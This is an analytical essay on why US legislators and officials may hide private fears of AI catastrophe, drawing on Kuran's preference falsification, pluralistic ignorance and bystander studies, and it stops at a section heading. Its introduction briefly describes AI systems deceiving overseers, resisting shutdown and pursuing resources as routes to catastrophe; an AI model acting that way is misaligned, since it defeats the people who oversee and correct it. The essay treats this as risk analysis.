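# Preference Falsification and Common Knowledge in Official Silence about AI Catastrophe

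## The silence to be explained and the argument in five premises

In the mid-2020s, a few advocates who met US legislators and their staff to discuss artificial intelligence reported that some of these officials feared a catastrophe in private but avoided the subject in public. Three concepts from social science suggest an explanation for this silence. *Preference falsification* means stating a public position that differs from one's private opinion because of expected social or career consequences. *Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. These concepts also underlie a proposal for ending the silence, which holds that if enough respected people sign a public warning, officials will learn that others share their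 worry and will start to voice it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. An AI catastrophe is mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. People might cause one by, for instance, using AI to design a biological weapon, or an AI system might do so itself after deceiving its overseers and resisting shutdown. People could lose control of an AI system even if it had no malice. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) argues that engineers grow modern systems from data without writing each line, so a system can end up with goals nobody intended, and that a capable enough system competes with people for resources because more resources help with almost any goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that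 AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The puzzle about officials doesn't depend on whether such estimates are right, since people can hide a fear even if it is mistaken.

### What advocates heard, and what officials put on record

The most striking report comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in mid-2025, Soares described a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that AI would improve itself into superintelligence and kill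 everyone, in a process that could start within three years. Soares added that members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would yet endorse it publicly.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes attitudes further down the hierarchy. Orpheus, a pseudonymous advocate then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Orpheus had expected ridicule, but many staffers seemed concerned about extinction, and some volunteered that they worried about AI like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. They were glad that somebody was working on the problem, but had no plans to work on it themselves and did not expect their member of Congress to either. Orpheus counted about four who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help advance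 a bill.

All of this is testimony from advocates about conversations that nobody else can check. Soares repeats what appears to be the same dinner story in the book's online supplement (Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*), so it should count once. Soares also mentions a more awkward problem raised by critics, that elected officials may simply tell supporters what they want to hear. Orpheus likewise warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. Officials may therefore shade the truth in private too, including over dinner, to please an advocate who fears superintelligence.

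The public side of the contrast is easier to document. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives, civil society groups and experts. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risks once, in a report that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Roll Call suggested that some in the tech industry had told lawmakers the fears were overblown, which would explain the omission without anybody hiding anything. A blog post, *Waking up to AGI* (2025), described influential people in Washington as reluctant to talk about an AI takeover.

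Still, the silence was never complete. Representative Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the scientists. Beall (2025) testified at a House hearing in June 2025 that the race to superintelligence got less attention than the race with China because it was unprecedented and harder to grasp. Representative Jill Tokuda took up the point and called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Soares's complaint about endorsements is also out of date. Representative Brad Sherman, who had raised the subject in a speech as early as 2007, has since cited the book in support of a bill on which Soares advised, according to Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. The silence to be explained is therefore a shortage of public statements relative to private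 worry, if the private worry was as common as the advocates believed.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning a signal that makes it socially safe to act alarmed. On May 30, 2023, *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* (Verma, 2023) covered the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by one of the briefers (García Martínez), reports that the advocacy group ControlAI briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from late 2024, and that about a third of them then publicly backed its campaign on extinction risk. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 dozens of members of Congress called for urgent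 action within days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning.

### Whose silence

"Officials" includes legislators, their staff, civil servants and national security personnel, who differ in how freely they can speak. Legislators may say nearly anything, but must answer for it to voters, donors, party leaders and colleagues. Staffers speak only in the member's name. Most of the people Orpheus met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. A worried legislative correspondent who keeps quiet in public is doing what the job requires. Civil servants generally need clearance before they comment on policy. National security personnel also have duties of secrecy, some of which last beyond their employment.

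An observer can learn more from a legislator's silence than from a civil servant's, because the legislator had a choice. The endorsements of Soares's book show how hard it is to tell chosen silence from required silence. MIRI reports that Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals and five gave strong praise, while most elected officials declined to comment. The endorsers Soares lists include Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy, both former directors on the White House National Security Council staff, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Leaving government removes the formal rules and much of the career risk at the same time, so their candor cannot show which of the two keeps serving officials quiet. It also doesn't show that they held the view while in office, since they may have formed it on reading the book. One endorser,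 the retired general Jack Shanahan, said he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction but recommended precautions anyway.

### Three things that can come apart

A private opinion is what a person believes. A public position is what the person says or signs where others can see it. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, and the most important one here is an official's guess about colleagues' private opinions.

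Helen Marsh, an invented legislator, sits in a chamber of 100. She privately believes that there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years and that the government should act, but in interviews about AI she talks about deepfakes and jobs. She guesses that five of her colleagues share her fear, but forty do. If she learned this, she might well decide that speaking out was safer than she had thought.

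Marsh might instead already know that forty colleagues agree with her, and keep quiet because the chair of her committee dislikes the topic. Telling her about the forty would then change nothing. Or she might never have thought about superintelligence, and talk about deepfakes because her constituents write to her about them. She would give the same interviews and have nothing to hide. She might even think the idea absurd and sign a warning about it to please a local campaign group, in which case her public position would overstate her private opinion. Someone who had only the interviews and the signature could not tell which version of Marsh they came from.

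Real cases have the same ambiguity, and sometimes a remark resolves part of it. Transformer reports that at the June 2025 hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He was voicing a second-order belief, a guess that his colleagues were alarmed. Other officials are quiet because they are not worried. In September 2026 the senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Anonymity made candor less risky, and the Democrat used it to disagree. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials dismissed the apocalyptic warnings outright that same week.

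### The shared-concern explanation

The claim that expert statements change officials' conduct by revealing that a worry they already had is widely shared can be called the shared-concern explanation. Something close to it appears in the preamble to the 2023 statement, where the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took them seriously. Applied to officials, the explanation has five premises:

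1. Many officials were privately worried about AI catastrophe.
2. They hid the worry because they expected a penalty for voicing it.
3. They underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed.
4. A public statement corrected that estimate.
5. The correction changed what they said or did.

The explanation needs all five premises. If officials were not already worried, a statement could not reveal their hidden concern, and any change in them came from persuasion. If they were worried but silent for lack of time, they were not staying silent to avoid a penalty. If they already knew how many colleagues agreed with them, the statement did not teach them that. If the statement did not change their estimates of that number, it did not work by correcting them. If the corrected estimates did not change what anyone did, they cannot explain officials' conduct. Even someone who finds each premise fairly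 likely should be cautious about the whole explanation. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

The premises must also hold of the same people. It would not be enough for thirty legislators to be secretly worried and thirty others to misjudge their colleagues. The evidence is fragmentary and comes from different groups: staffers in 2023, an unnamed elected official in or before 2025, and UK parliamentarians in between. Even if it supports every premise when combined, the premises may not all hold of any actual official.

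A statement may still be useful even if the explanation fails. It might persuade people, protect them from criticism by letting them cite a Nobel laureate, or move AI up a crowded agenda. Those are different mechanisms that call for different tactics.

Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. The best evidence of private worry would be a survey that officials trusted to stay confidential. Without one, ignorance is a serious alternative to concealment as an explanation for their silence. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of the UK parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots, and people who have barely considered superintelligence are unlikely to be hiding a fear of it. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves sometimes lean toward ignorance as the explanation. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*,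 from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they name getting people to understand the threat as the major impediment, which fits poorly with the idea that officials already understand it and dare not say so.

Evidence for the expected penalty has to concern motives. The anonymous committee Democrat told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, so in at least one office the penalty was real, and the lawmaker imposing it was sincere. The staffers who met Orpheus and hath's advocate didn't act because AI was one of about a hundred things on their list. Fear of ridicule and a heavy workload both lead to public silence. One way to tell them apart is to look for officials who speak up when the penalty decreases but their workload stays the same.

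Showing that officials underestimated their colleagues requires both their estimate and the true figure. Soares's dinner story gives neither. It reports one official's fear, but not what that official believed the rest of Congress thought. Johnson's remark at the hearing is evidence against underestimation, though weak because it is a single remark.

To show that a statement corrected the guesses, a researcher would have to measure them before and after, preferably with a comparison group that had not seen it. The 2023 statement is a harder case because its signatories were mostly scientists and company executives. A legislator reading the list learns what Hinton thinks but must still infer what other legislators think.

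Conduct is the easiest part to observe, since speeches, bills and signatures are public. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, found roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress whose public statements took AGI seriously. One AI model searched for each member's statements and another scored them, a method described in the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) with a warning that such summaries are subjective and noisy. Repeating the count over time could show when members began to speak, but not whether they had been worried for years or had only recently heard of superintelligence.

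## Preference falsification: hiding a concern one already has

The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory of preference falsification in papers from the late 1980s onward and in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In the book, he calls a private opinion a private preference and a public position a public preference, according to Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. The theory is relevant to the first two premises of the shared-concern explanation, that officials were worried and that they feared a penalty for saying so.

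### What a public position pays

In Kuran's account, a person choosing a public position weighs three payoffs. The intrinsic payoff comes from what society ends up doing, the reputational payoff from how others treat someone who holds that position, and the expressive payoff from speaking one's mind. The economist Eric Rasmusen illustrates them on a scale of policies from 0 to 100 (Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*). Suppose a person wants society to choose 30, would feel most honest saying 30, and would please others most by saying 70. If she cares little about reputation, she says 30. If she cares little about honesty and doubts that her voice will affect the decision, she says 70. Most people choose a position somewhere in between.

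Helen Marsh, the invented legislator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, might do the same. On a scale from 0 (leaving AI companies alone) to 100 (banning superintelligence), she might want 80 but know that her colleagues would be happiest with 20. She might then publicly call for voluntary safety tests, at about 40, and listeners would take her for a moderate.

The formal model is older than the book. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprised almost everyone, including the people who led them. For someone with private preference x, he wrote the payoff from taking public position y as

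V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputational payoff, which grows with the share of people who already support that position in public. N is the payoff from integrity, which corresponds to the expressive payoff in the book. It is greatest when y equals x and shrinks as the two move apart. Kuran left out the intrinsic payoff because an ordinary citizen has almost no influence over whether a government falls. The integrity term explains why people don't all change sides together. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters switched to Ayatollah Khomeini, but those who most preferred the Shah stayed longest, some at great risk.

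A simplified version with numbers shows when a worried official would stop being silent. Let s be the share of colleagues who have already spoken publicly about AI catastrophe. Suppose that speaking honestly is worth 2 to the official and costs 6 − 10s in reputation, so that every colleague who speaks makes it cheaper for the next. Silence pays 0. The net payoff from speaking is then

2 − (6 − 10s) = 10s − 4

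When a tenth of colleagues have spoken, the cost of speaking is 5. Honesty is worth 2 to the official, who would therefore lose 3 by speaking and keeps quiet. At s = 0.4 the cost has dropped to 2, equal to the value of honesty, so the official speaks at this threshold and above it. In general, if honesty is worth e and the cost is c − ks, the threshold is (c − e)/k. An official who valued honesty at 4 would speak once a fifth of colleagues had done so, and one who valued it at 6 would speak even if no one else had.

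In this formula, s counts only colleagues who have spoken. If forty members of Marsh's chamber share her fear but none has said so, s is still zero. In Kuran's model, people act on the proportion of people they expect to speak, so learning about the forty would help Marsh only if she then expected many of them to speak, which depends on their own thresholds.

Kuran also weights each person's position by influence, so a party leader may count for more than dozens of backbenchers. Suppose the leader accounts for 30 percent of the pressure on a member and the rank and file for the other 70. If half the rank and file speak, s is 0.35, and a member with a threshold of 0.4 stays silent. If the leader then joins them, s rises to 0.65 and the member speaks. Republicans in Congress faced something like this in September 2026, when President Trump was dismissing the dangers of AI as a "hoax". More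 than a dozen Republican lawmakers nevertheless told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The leader's disapproval was evidently not enough to keep those members silent.

Leaving out the intrinsic payoff is riskier when modelling legislators than when modelling citizens in a revolution. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may decide the matter, and may therefore exaggerate or tone down a position to get their way. Suppose Marsh values a law at 100 and thinks her speech would raise its chances by one percentage point. Speaking is now worth 3 to her, and her threshold falls to 0.3. If she instead thinks an early speech would make the cause look eccentric and lower the law's chances by one point, speaking is worth only 1, her threshold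 rises to 0.5, and her silence is partly strategic.

Penalties for speaking out are milder in a democracy than in the Shah's Iran. *Insincere deliberation and democratic failure* (Kuran, 1998) argues that social pressure discourages honest communication in democracies too, and that schemes to improve public deliberation overlook this pressure. But a member of Congress risks losing a donor or a primary election rather than going to prison, so for many members the value of honesty could outweigh the harm to their reputation. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) notes that public scorn can even feel like a reward to people whose fellow dissidents admire them.

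### How silence spoils what others know

People who hide a preference often hide facts as well. Kuran and Sunstein describe both at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where fear of buried chemical waste led to the relocation of residents. They use the term "knowledge falsification" for officials' endorsement of reports of a huge danger despite knowing of data that made the reports suspect. Officials who pretended to approve of a relocation plan they thought ludicrous were falsifying their preferences.

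An official who plays down a danger can falsify both preferences and knowledge. If Marsh votes against a bill she privately supports, she falsifies a preference. If she also tells her committee that no serious scientist expects people to lose control of AI, after several have told her they do, she falsifies knowledge, and colleagues who rely on her lose evidence they could have used. Even if they suspect that she is shading the truth, they may believe too much of what she says. According to Kuran and Sunstein, people who know that public statements are partly feigned often don't discount them enough. If doubters keep quiet for long enough, people who depend on public discussion stop having doubts.

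This complicates the contrast between hidden fear and plain ignorance, because a legislature whose worried members stayed silent would gradually fill with newcomers who had never heard of the idea. Congress's history fits that sequence poorly, though, because members never went from discussing superintelligence widely to keeping quiet about it. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that senators were so far behind on AI that Schumer held three briefings for all senators and nine closed-door forums in the 2023–24 Congress. AI then received little attention until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too powerful to release publicly. Many senators had probably never considered superintelligence.

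Ignorance can also make it harder for people who do worry to speak. Kuran and Sunstein observe that people sometimes falsify their preferences just to avoid explaining themselves, since the burden of proof falls on whoever departs from the common view. A legislator who says on television that AI could kill everyone can expect the interviewer to ask how, and how soon. A legislator who isn't sure of the answers may prefer to talk about deepfakes, even if nobody would laugh at the larger worry. A good briefing would make it easier for that legislator to speak without changing s.

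### What the testimony supports

Most of the direct evidence that officials hid such fears comes from Soares. He says an elected official told him over dinner that superintelligence could begin to threaten everyone within three years. The story supports premise 1, at least for one person. It doesn't establish premise 2, because Soares doesn't name the official, so nobody can check whether the official had already said this publicly, as Representative Sherman had.

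The people Soares saw holding back at that dinner were the other guests, who worried about AI but would go no further than talking about Iranian nuclear material. In the essay MIRI published, he blames this on cowardice and complains that people who work in AI policy often hold back this way. If he is right, some of the best-documented preference falsification about AI catastrophe is by advocates. It could also mislead officials, who might conclude from such dinners that even people who worry about AI professionally find superintelligence too strange to mention.

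The members of Congress who praised the book privately but would not endorse it come closer to supporting premise 2, because Soares reports both the praise and the refusal. He doesn't say how many there were or why they declined. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a flat prediction, so Marsh, who puts the risk at one in ten, could be sincere both in praising the book and in refusing to endorse it. Politicians also praise many books whose authors they meet. Soares himself adds "for whatever that's worth" when he mentions the private praise in the MIRI essay.

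The seven national security professionals are a firmer basis for an estimate, since Soares reports the outcome for every one he remembers approaching. Five praised the book strongly, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh cited a lack of time, which Soares thought might be a polite way of showing no interest. Five out of seven is a high rate, but the sample is tiny. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky had picked the seven at random, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such people who would praise the book strongly would run from about 29 to 96 percent, and they presumably picked people they thought worth asking. Responses from other groups were mixed. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, while people they reached through friends of friends, such as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, mostly gave solid endorsements.

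Soares also had an interest in how readers took these stories. In the MIRI essay, he asks readers to preorder the book and argues that officials respond well to blunt talk about extinction. Stories of officials who secretly agreed with him would help sell the book and support the argument. He does report the refusals as well as the praise, and he says he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners, so he may know of stronger cases. A friend who had helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had less reason to be impressed, having disagreed with Soares about how openly the bill should mention extinction. The friend found the endorsements somewhat more favorable than expected, but still wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have been wise.

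A named official's statement that they had feared an AI catastrophe while in office, hidden that fear and known why they hid it would be stronger evidence than any of this. None of the former officials whose praise for the book Soares quotes says this. Jon Wolfsthal, once a special assistant to the president for national security affairs, wrote of a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Emma Sky, a former political adviser to the commander of US forces in Iraq, called the book essential reading.

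Without such accounts, one can look for officials who now expect a smaller penalty for speaking out. Senator Mitt Romney had already announced his retirement when Roll Call reported in June 2024 that he and others wanted restrictions on dangerous outcomes from AI. It also reported that a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue of AI's threat to humans, which the Senate's road map had largely avoided. Romney's candor fits the theory, since he no longer faced reelection. But it is weak support, because he had also defied his party when he still had elections ahead of him.

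### Other reasons for saying nothing

Several senators who dismiss the warnings seem to mean it. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes three of them by name. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a reporter in September 2026 that the alarm looked like rent-seeking by giant companies, an attempt to get rules that would shut out competitors. Rick Scott recalled hearing companies ask for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and took it to mean that they wanted no competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. Cruz had by then been arguing against AI regulation for more than a year. The MIRI essay quotes his earlier claim that it would set the United States behind China. His consistency suggests sincerity, though loyalty to a party line would also produce it.

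An official can also fear a catastrophe and still have no hidden policy preference. After Vice President J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. According to the MIRI essay, some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares took it as a good one because Vance was engaging with the real issue. Either way, Vance gave his reason openly. Kuran's theory is about what people want done, while premise 1 is about what they fear. A legislator who is frightened of AI but more frightened of falling behind China may be honest in voting against restrictions.

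Civil servants and military officers often speak for an institution. When Pentagon officials dismissed the September 2026 warnings as a cyclical panic about data centers, as The Korea Daily reported, they may have been giving their own opinion or their department's. The difference matters because a department may punish contradiction just as heavily when other people speak out. In the example with numbers, if the penalty is a flat 6 whatever the value of s, an official who values honesty at 2 has no threshold and stays silent even if every outside expert signs a warning. The official could speak as soon as the department changed its position.

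Secrecy rules work a little differently because they mainly protect facts. An intelligence analyst who has read a classified assessment of an AI system might be allowed to say that AI worries her but not why. Since an alarming claim without reasons is easy to ridicule, the rule also increases the risk to her reputation. If the government declassified the assessment, she could speak more easily even if her colleagues' views stayed the same.

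Soares describes advocates who recommend talking about job loss, terrorists using chatbots or the water that data centers use instead of extinction, because they expect these concerns to get a better hearing. He objects that listeners notice when a speaker's arguments don't match the speaker's real concern, and that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. He and a friend drew different conclusions from the failure of SB 1047, a bill that, roughly speaking, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor then vetoed it. The friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid and that politicians took it for a gift to big companies, because nobody who expected extinction would respond by asking for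 annual reports. He concedes in the MIRI essay that the outcome fitted both views.

Officials could use the same tactic, and an audience would have trouble telling it from preference falsification, since in both cases a legislator who wants 80 says 40. If the penalty for frankness disappeared but the milder message still won more votes, a legislator who had been protecting her reputation would say what she thought, while a tactician would keep talking about deepfakes.

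Others may think it pointless to speak. According to Soares, various officials in Washington agree with him but lack the power to solve the problem unless far more officials get involved. Such an official might fear no penalty but stay silent because speaking takes effort and a lone voice changes nothing. News that many colleagues were ready to act could end that silence by making success more likely. This would closely resemble the shared-concern explanation, but premise 2 would be false because the official had no penalty to escape.

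### When skeptics feign alarm

Once alarm becomes popular, the same incentives can make people overstate it. In the numerical example, the penalty for voicing alarm is 6 − 10s, which reaches zero at s = 0.6 and then becomes a reward. If a skeptic would lose 2 in integrity by voicing a fear he doesn't have, his net gain from feigning alarm is (10s − 6) − 2, or 10s − 8, which is positive when s exceeds 0.8.

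| Share of colleagues who have voiced alarm (s) | Worried official's net payoff from voicing alarm | Skeptic's net payoff from voicing alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | −7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 |

With these payoffs, worried officials hide their fear when s is below 0.4, and skeptics pretend to share it when s is above 0.8. The number of officials who voice alarm matches the number who feel it only when s is between 0.4 and 0.8.

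Officials may also feign alarm before any pressure exists. Kuran and Sunstein imagine an official who believes a waste spill is harmless but talks as if it might not be, in case the public later decides it is dangerous and calls her weak on the environment. They call this reputational insurance. Its downside is that she gives up the chance to be known as one of the first to judge the spill correctly. A legislator who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe has a similar reason to sign a warning about it, since few voters will punish excess caution, and a serious accident would embarrass legislators who had scoffed at the risk.

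The senior committee Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong may be a hidden skeptic. Solender reports that the lawmaker also supported a select committee on AI, because "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI at length when such a panel could do the work. Anyone who saw only this support could have mistaken it for alarm. Kuran illustrates the general point in *Private and Public Preferences* (online edition, 2008) with a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want the government to change.

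Democrats and Republicans faced different pressures that month. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks as Trump largely brushes* (2026) reported that the calls for urgent action came mostly from Democrats, while Trump largely brushed off the concerns. A skeptical Democrat and a worried Republican could both have been misrepresenting their views at the same time. For each of them, the relevant s is the share among the people whose approval they need, not the share among all 535 members of Congress.

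A private dinner also has an audience. Kuran and Sunstein warn that when someone says different things to two groups, both versions may be insincere. Their example is a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to skeptical advisers, then exaggerates it to reporters who want a story. At a table full of people who fear superintelligence, s is close to 1, and with the payoffs above even a skeptic would claim to be afraid. Soares's elected official may have been doing this. But the official went much further than the other guests, who had mentioned only nuclear material. That is hard to explain as politeness unless the official already knew what the guests really thought.

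## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what colleagues think

Helen Marsh, the invented legislator, guesses that five members of her chamber share her fear of an AI catastrophe, when forty do. The chamber would be in a state of pluralistic ignorance if most members, rather than Marsh alone, made this mistake. Premise 3 of the shared-concern explanation is that officials in real legislatures made a similar mistake, underestimating how many colleagues agreed with them.

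According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023), the psychologist Floyd Allport wrote about an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz named it "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931. Allport reasoned that people need to know what their peers feel and do, but have to infer it from limited and possibly misleading evidence. When Katz surveyed college students, most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. The majority who favored admission believed they were a minority.

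"Ignorance" is a slightly misleading word, because people in this state are confident and wrong, not unsure, so a legislator who has no idea what colleagues think about superintelligence doesn't qualify. Definitions also differ in a way that matters for officials. *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology* (Sargent and Newman, 2021) defines the state as group members mistakenly believing that others differ systematically from themselves. Suppose one of Marsh's unworried colleagues also guesses that five members are worried. He is as wrong as she is, but he thinks most people agree with him, so only her mistake counts under this definition. The shared-concern explanation depends mainly on mistakes like hers, since he has no worry to reveal, but his mistake still matters a little because he may laugh at whoever speaks first.

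People also tend to assume that others resemble them, a bias psychologists call false consensus. This would raise Marsh's guess, but a group can show both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance. Suppose the forty worried members guess on average that twelve members are worried, while the sixty others guess two. The worried members guess higher, as false consensus predicts, but the average guess across the group is (40 × 12 + 60 × 2)/100, or six, still far below forty.

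### Misjudging without hiding, and hiding without misjudging

Preference falsification concerns what people say, and pluralistic ignorance concerns what they believe their colleagues think. Four versions of Marsh's chamber, each with forty worried members, show that either can occur without the other.

| | Most members guess that about five are worried | Most members know that forty are worried |
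|---|---|---|
| Worried members hide it | Each takes the others' silence for calm. | They have compared notes in private, but a committee chair punishes anyone who raises the subject. |
| Worried members don't hide it | They would tell anyone who asked, but reporters keep interviewing the same three AI enthusiasts. | They say so in speeches, and their colleagues listen. |

If someone published the true number of worried members, those in the chamber with the punitive chair would learn nothing new. Members of the chamber with the lazy reporters would learn something, but they had not been hiding their views. The news could lead members to voice hidden worry only where they had also misjudged their colleagues.

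Real groups can resemble the chamber with the lazy reporters. In large groups, Miller explains, people judge the whole from the members they can see, who are often unrepresentative. Prison guards and inmates both thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because hardliners acted as spokesmen. Students at Vassar, a liberal college, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because the most liberal were the loudest. These misjudgments can arise without anyone lying. As a committee chair, Senator Ted Cruz probably gets asked about AI more often than most senators, so his colleagues may hear more of his skepticism than of any backbencher's worry.

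In small groups, where everyone can see everyone else, the mistake has a different source. People put on a calm face, see other calm faces, and assume the others mean it. The source affects how long the mistake lasts. A legislator misled by a few loud colleagues can correct the impression by talking to more of them. If the others are all pretending, each new conversation strengthens the mistake, as it did for the subjects in *The Emperor's New Clothes*.

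### Smoke, and drinking at Princeton

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to danger when others are present. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors told to appear unconcerned. The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each student had behaved like those who sat alone, the chance of nobody in a group reporting it would have been 0.25³, or less than 2 percent. Only one of the 24 students reported it within the first four minutes.

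Latané and Darley suggested that nobody in a crowd wants to raise a false alarm, so each person acts calm while deciding what to do, and the others mistake the act for real calm. Miller offers two reasons why people who are pretending don't suspect others of pretending too. People overestimate how visible their own feelings are, so they think they look more alarmed than those around them. They also think they are unusually prone to embarrassment. In an experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants who didn't understand an assignment, and were too embarrassed to ask about it, assumed that the others hadn't asked because they understood it.

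However, the students who ignored the smoke may not have been hiding anything. They told the researchers afterward that they hadn't thought it was a fire. They might have been saving face, but Latané and Darley thought it more likely that the others' calm had changed how they interpreted the smoke. The same could happen to an official. If Marsh reads a frightening paper about AI, sees that no colleague is disturbed by it and concludes that it must be exaggerated, she stops worrying. A statement signed by scientists might worry her again, but it would do so by changing her mind.

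The experiment also doesn't show that crowds fail to act. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90 percent of the time, most often when many people were around. The presence of others can make each person less likely to act but make it more likely that somebody does. If ten bystanders each have only a 20 percent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Similarly, Brad Sherman and Ted Lieu could speak out while most of the worried members of Congress stayed quiet.

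In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance over a longer period, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how similar other students' comfort levels were. Over time, male students shifted their own attitudes toward the position they wrongly attributed to everyone else. In an earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz, almost two-thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view, and fewer than 20 percent chose one of two more permissive statements. Yet more than 60 percent thought that one of the permissive statements represented the campus view.

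A student who likes to appear responsible to researchers might understate her own comfort, which would produce some of the same gap. So it helps to have an experiment that tried to correct the misperception. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, randomly assigned new Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion. In one, a fellow student told them about the misperception and they talked about how it might have arisen. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, about 140 of them answered questions about their drinking. Those who had heard about the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

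Schroeder and Prentice found signs that the norm had less influence on students who had heard about the misperception. In the comparison group, students who feared other people's disapproval drank more if they thought the average student was comfortable with drinking. That pattern disappeared among students who had heard about the misperception. They seem to have learned that opinion was divided, and that they therefore had less reason to fear disapproval. Lower estimates of the average student's comfort don't seem to explain the difference between the groups, because these students' estimates were no lower than the comparison group's, and estimates fell by about the same amount in both groups over the semester.

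This result partly supports the shared-concern explanation, because it suggests that exposing pluralistic ignorance can change behavior for months. But premise 4 requires that a statement correct officials' estimates of how many colleagues agree, and in this study behavior differed between groups even though the estimates didn't. Marsh might speak up because she has found out that the chamber isn't unanimous, without ever learning that the true number is forty. The result is also fragile, because the difference in drinking barely reached statistical significance, the students reported their own drinking, and there was no comparison group without a discussion.

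### Whether AGI needs a fire alarm

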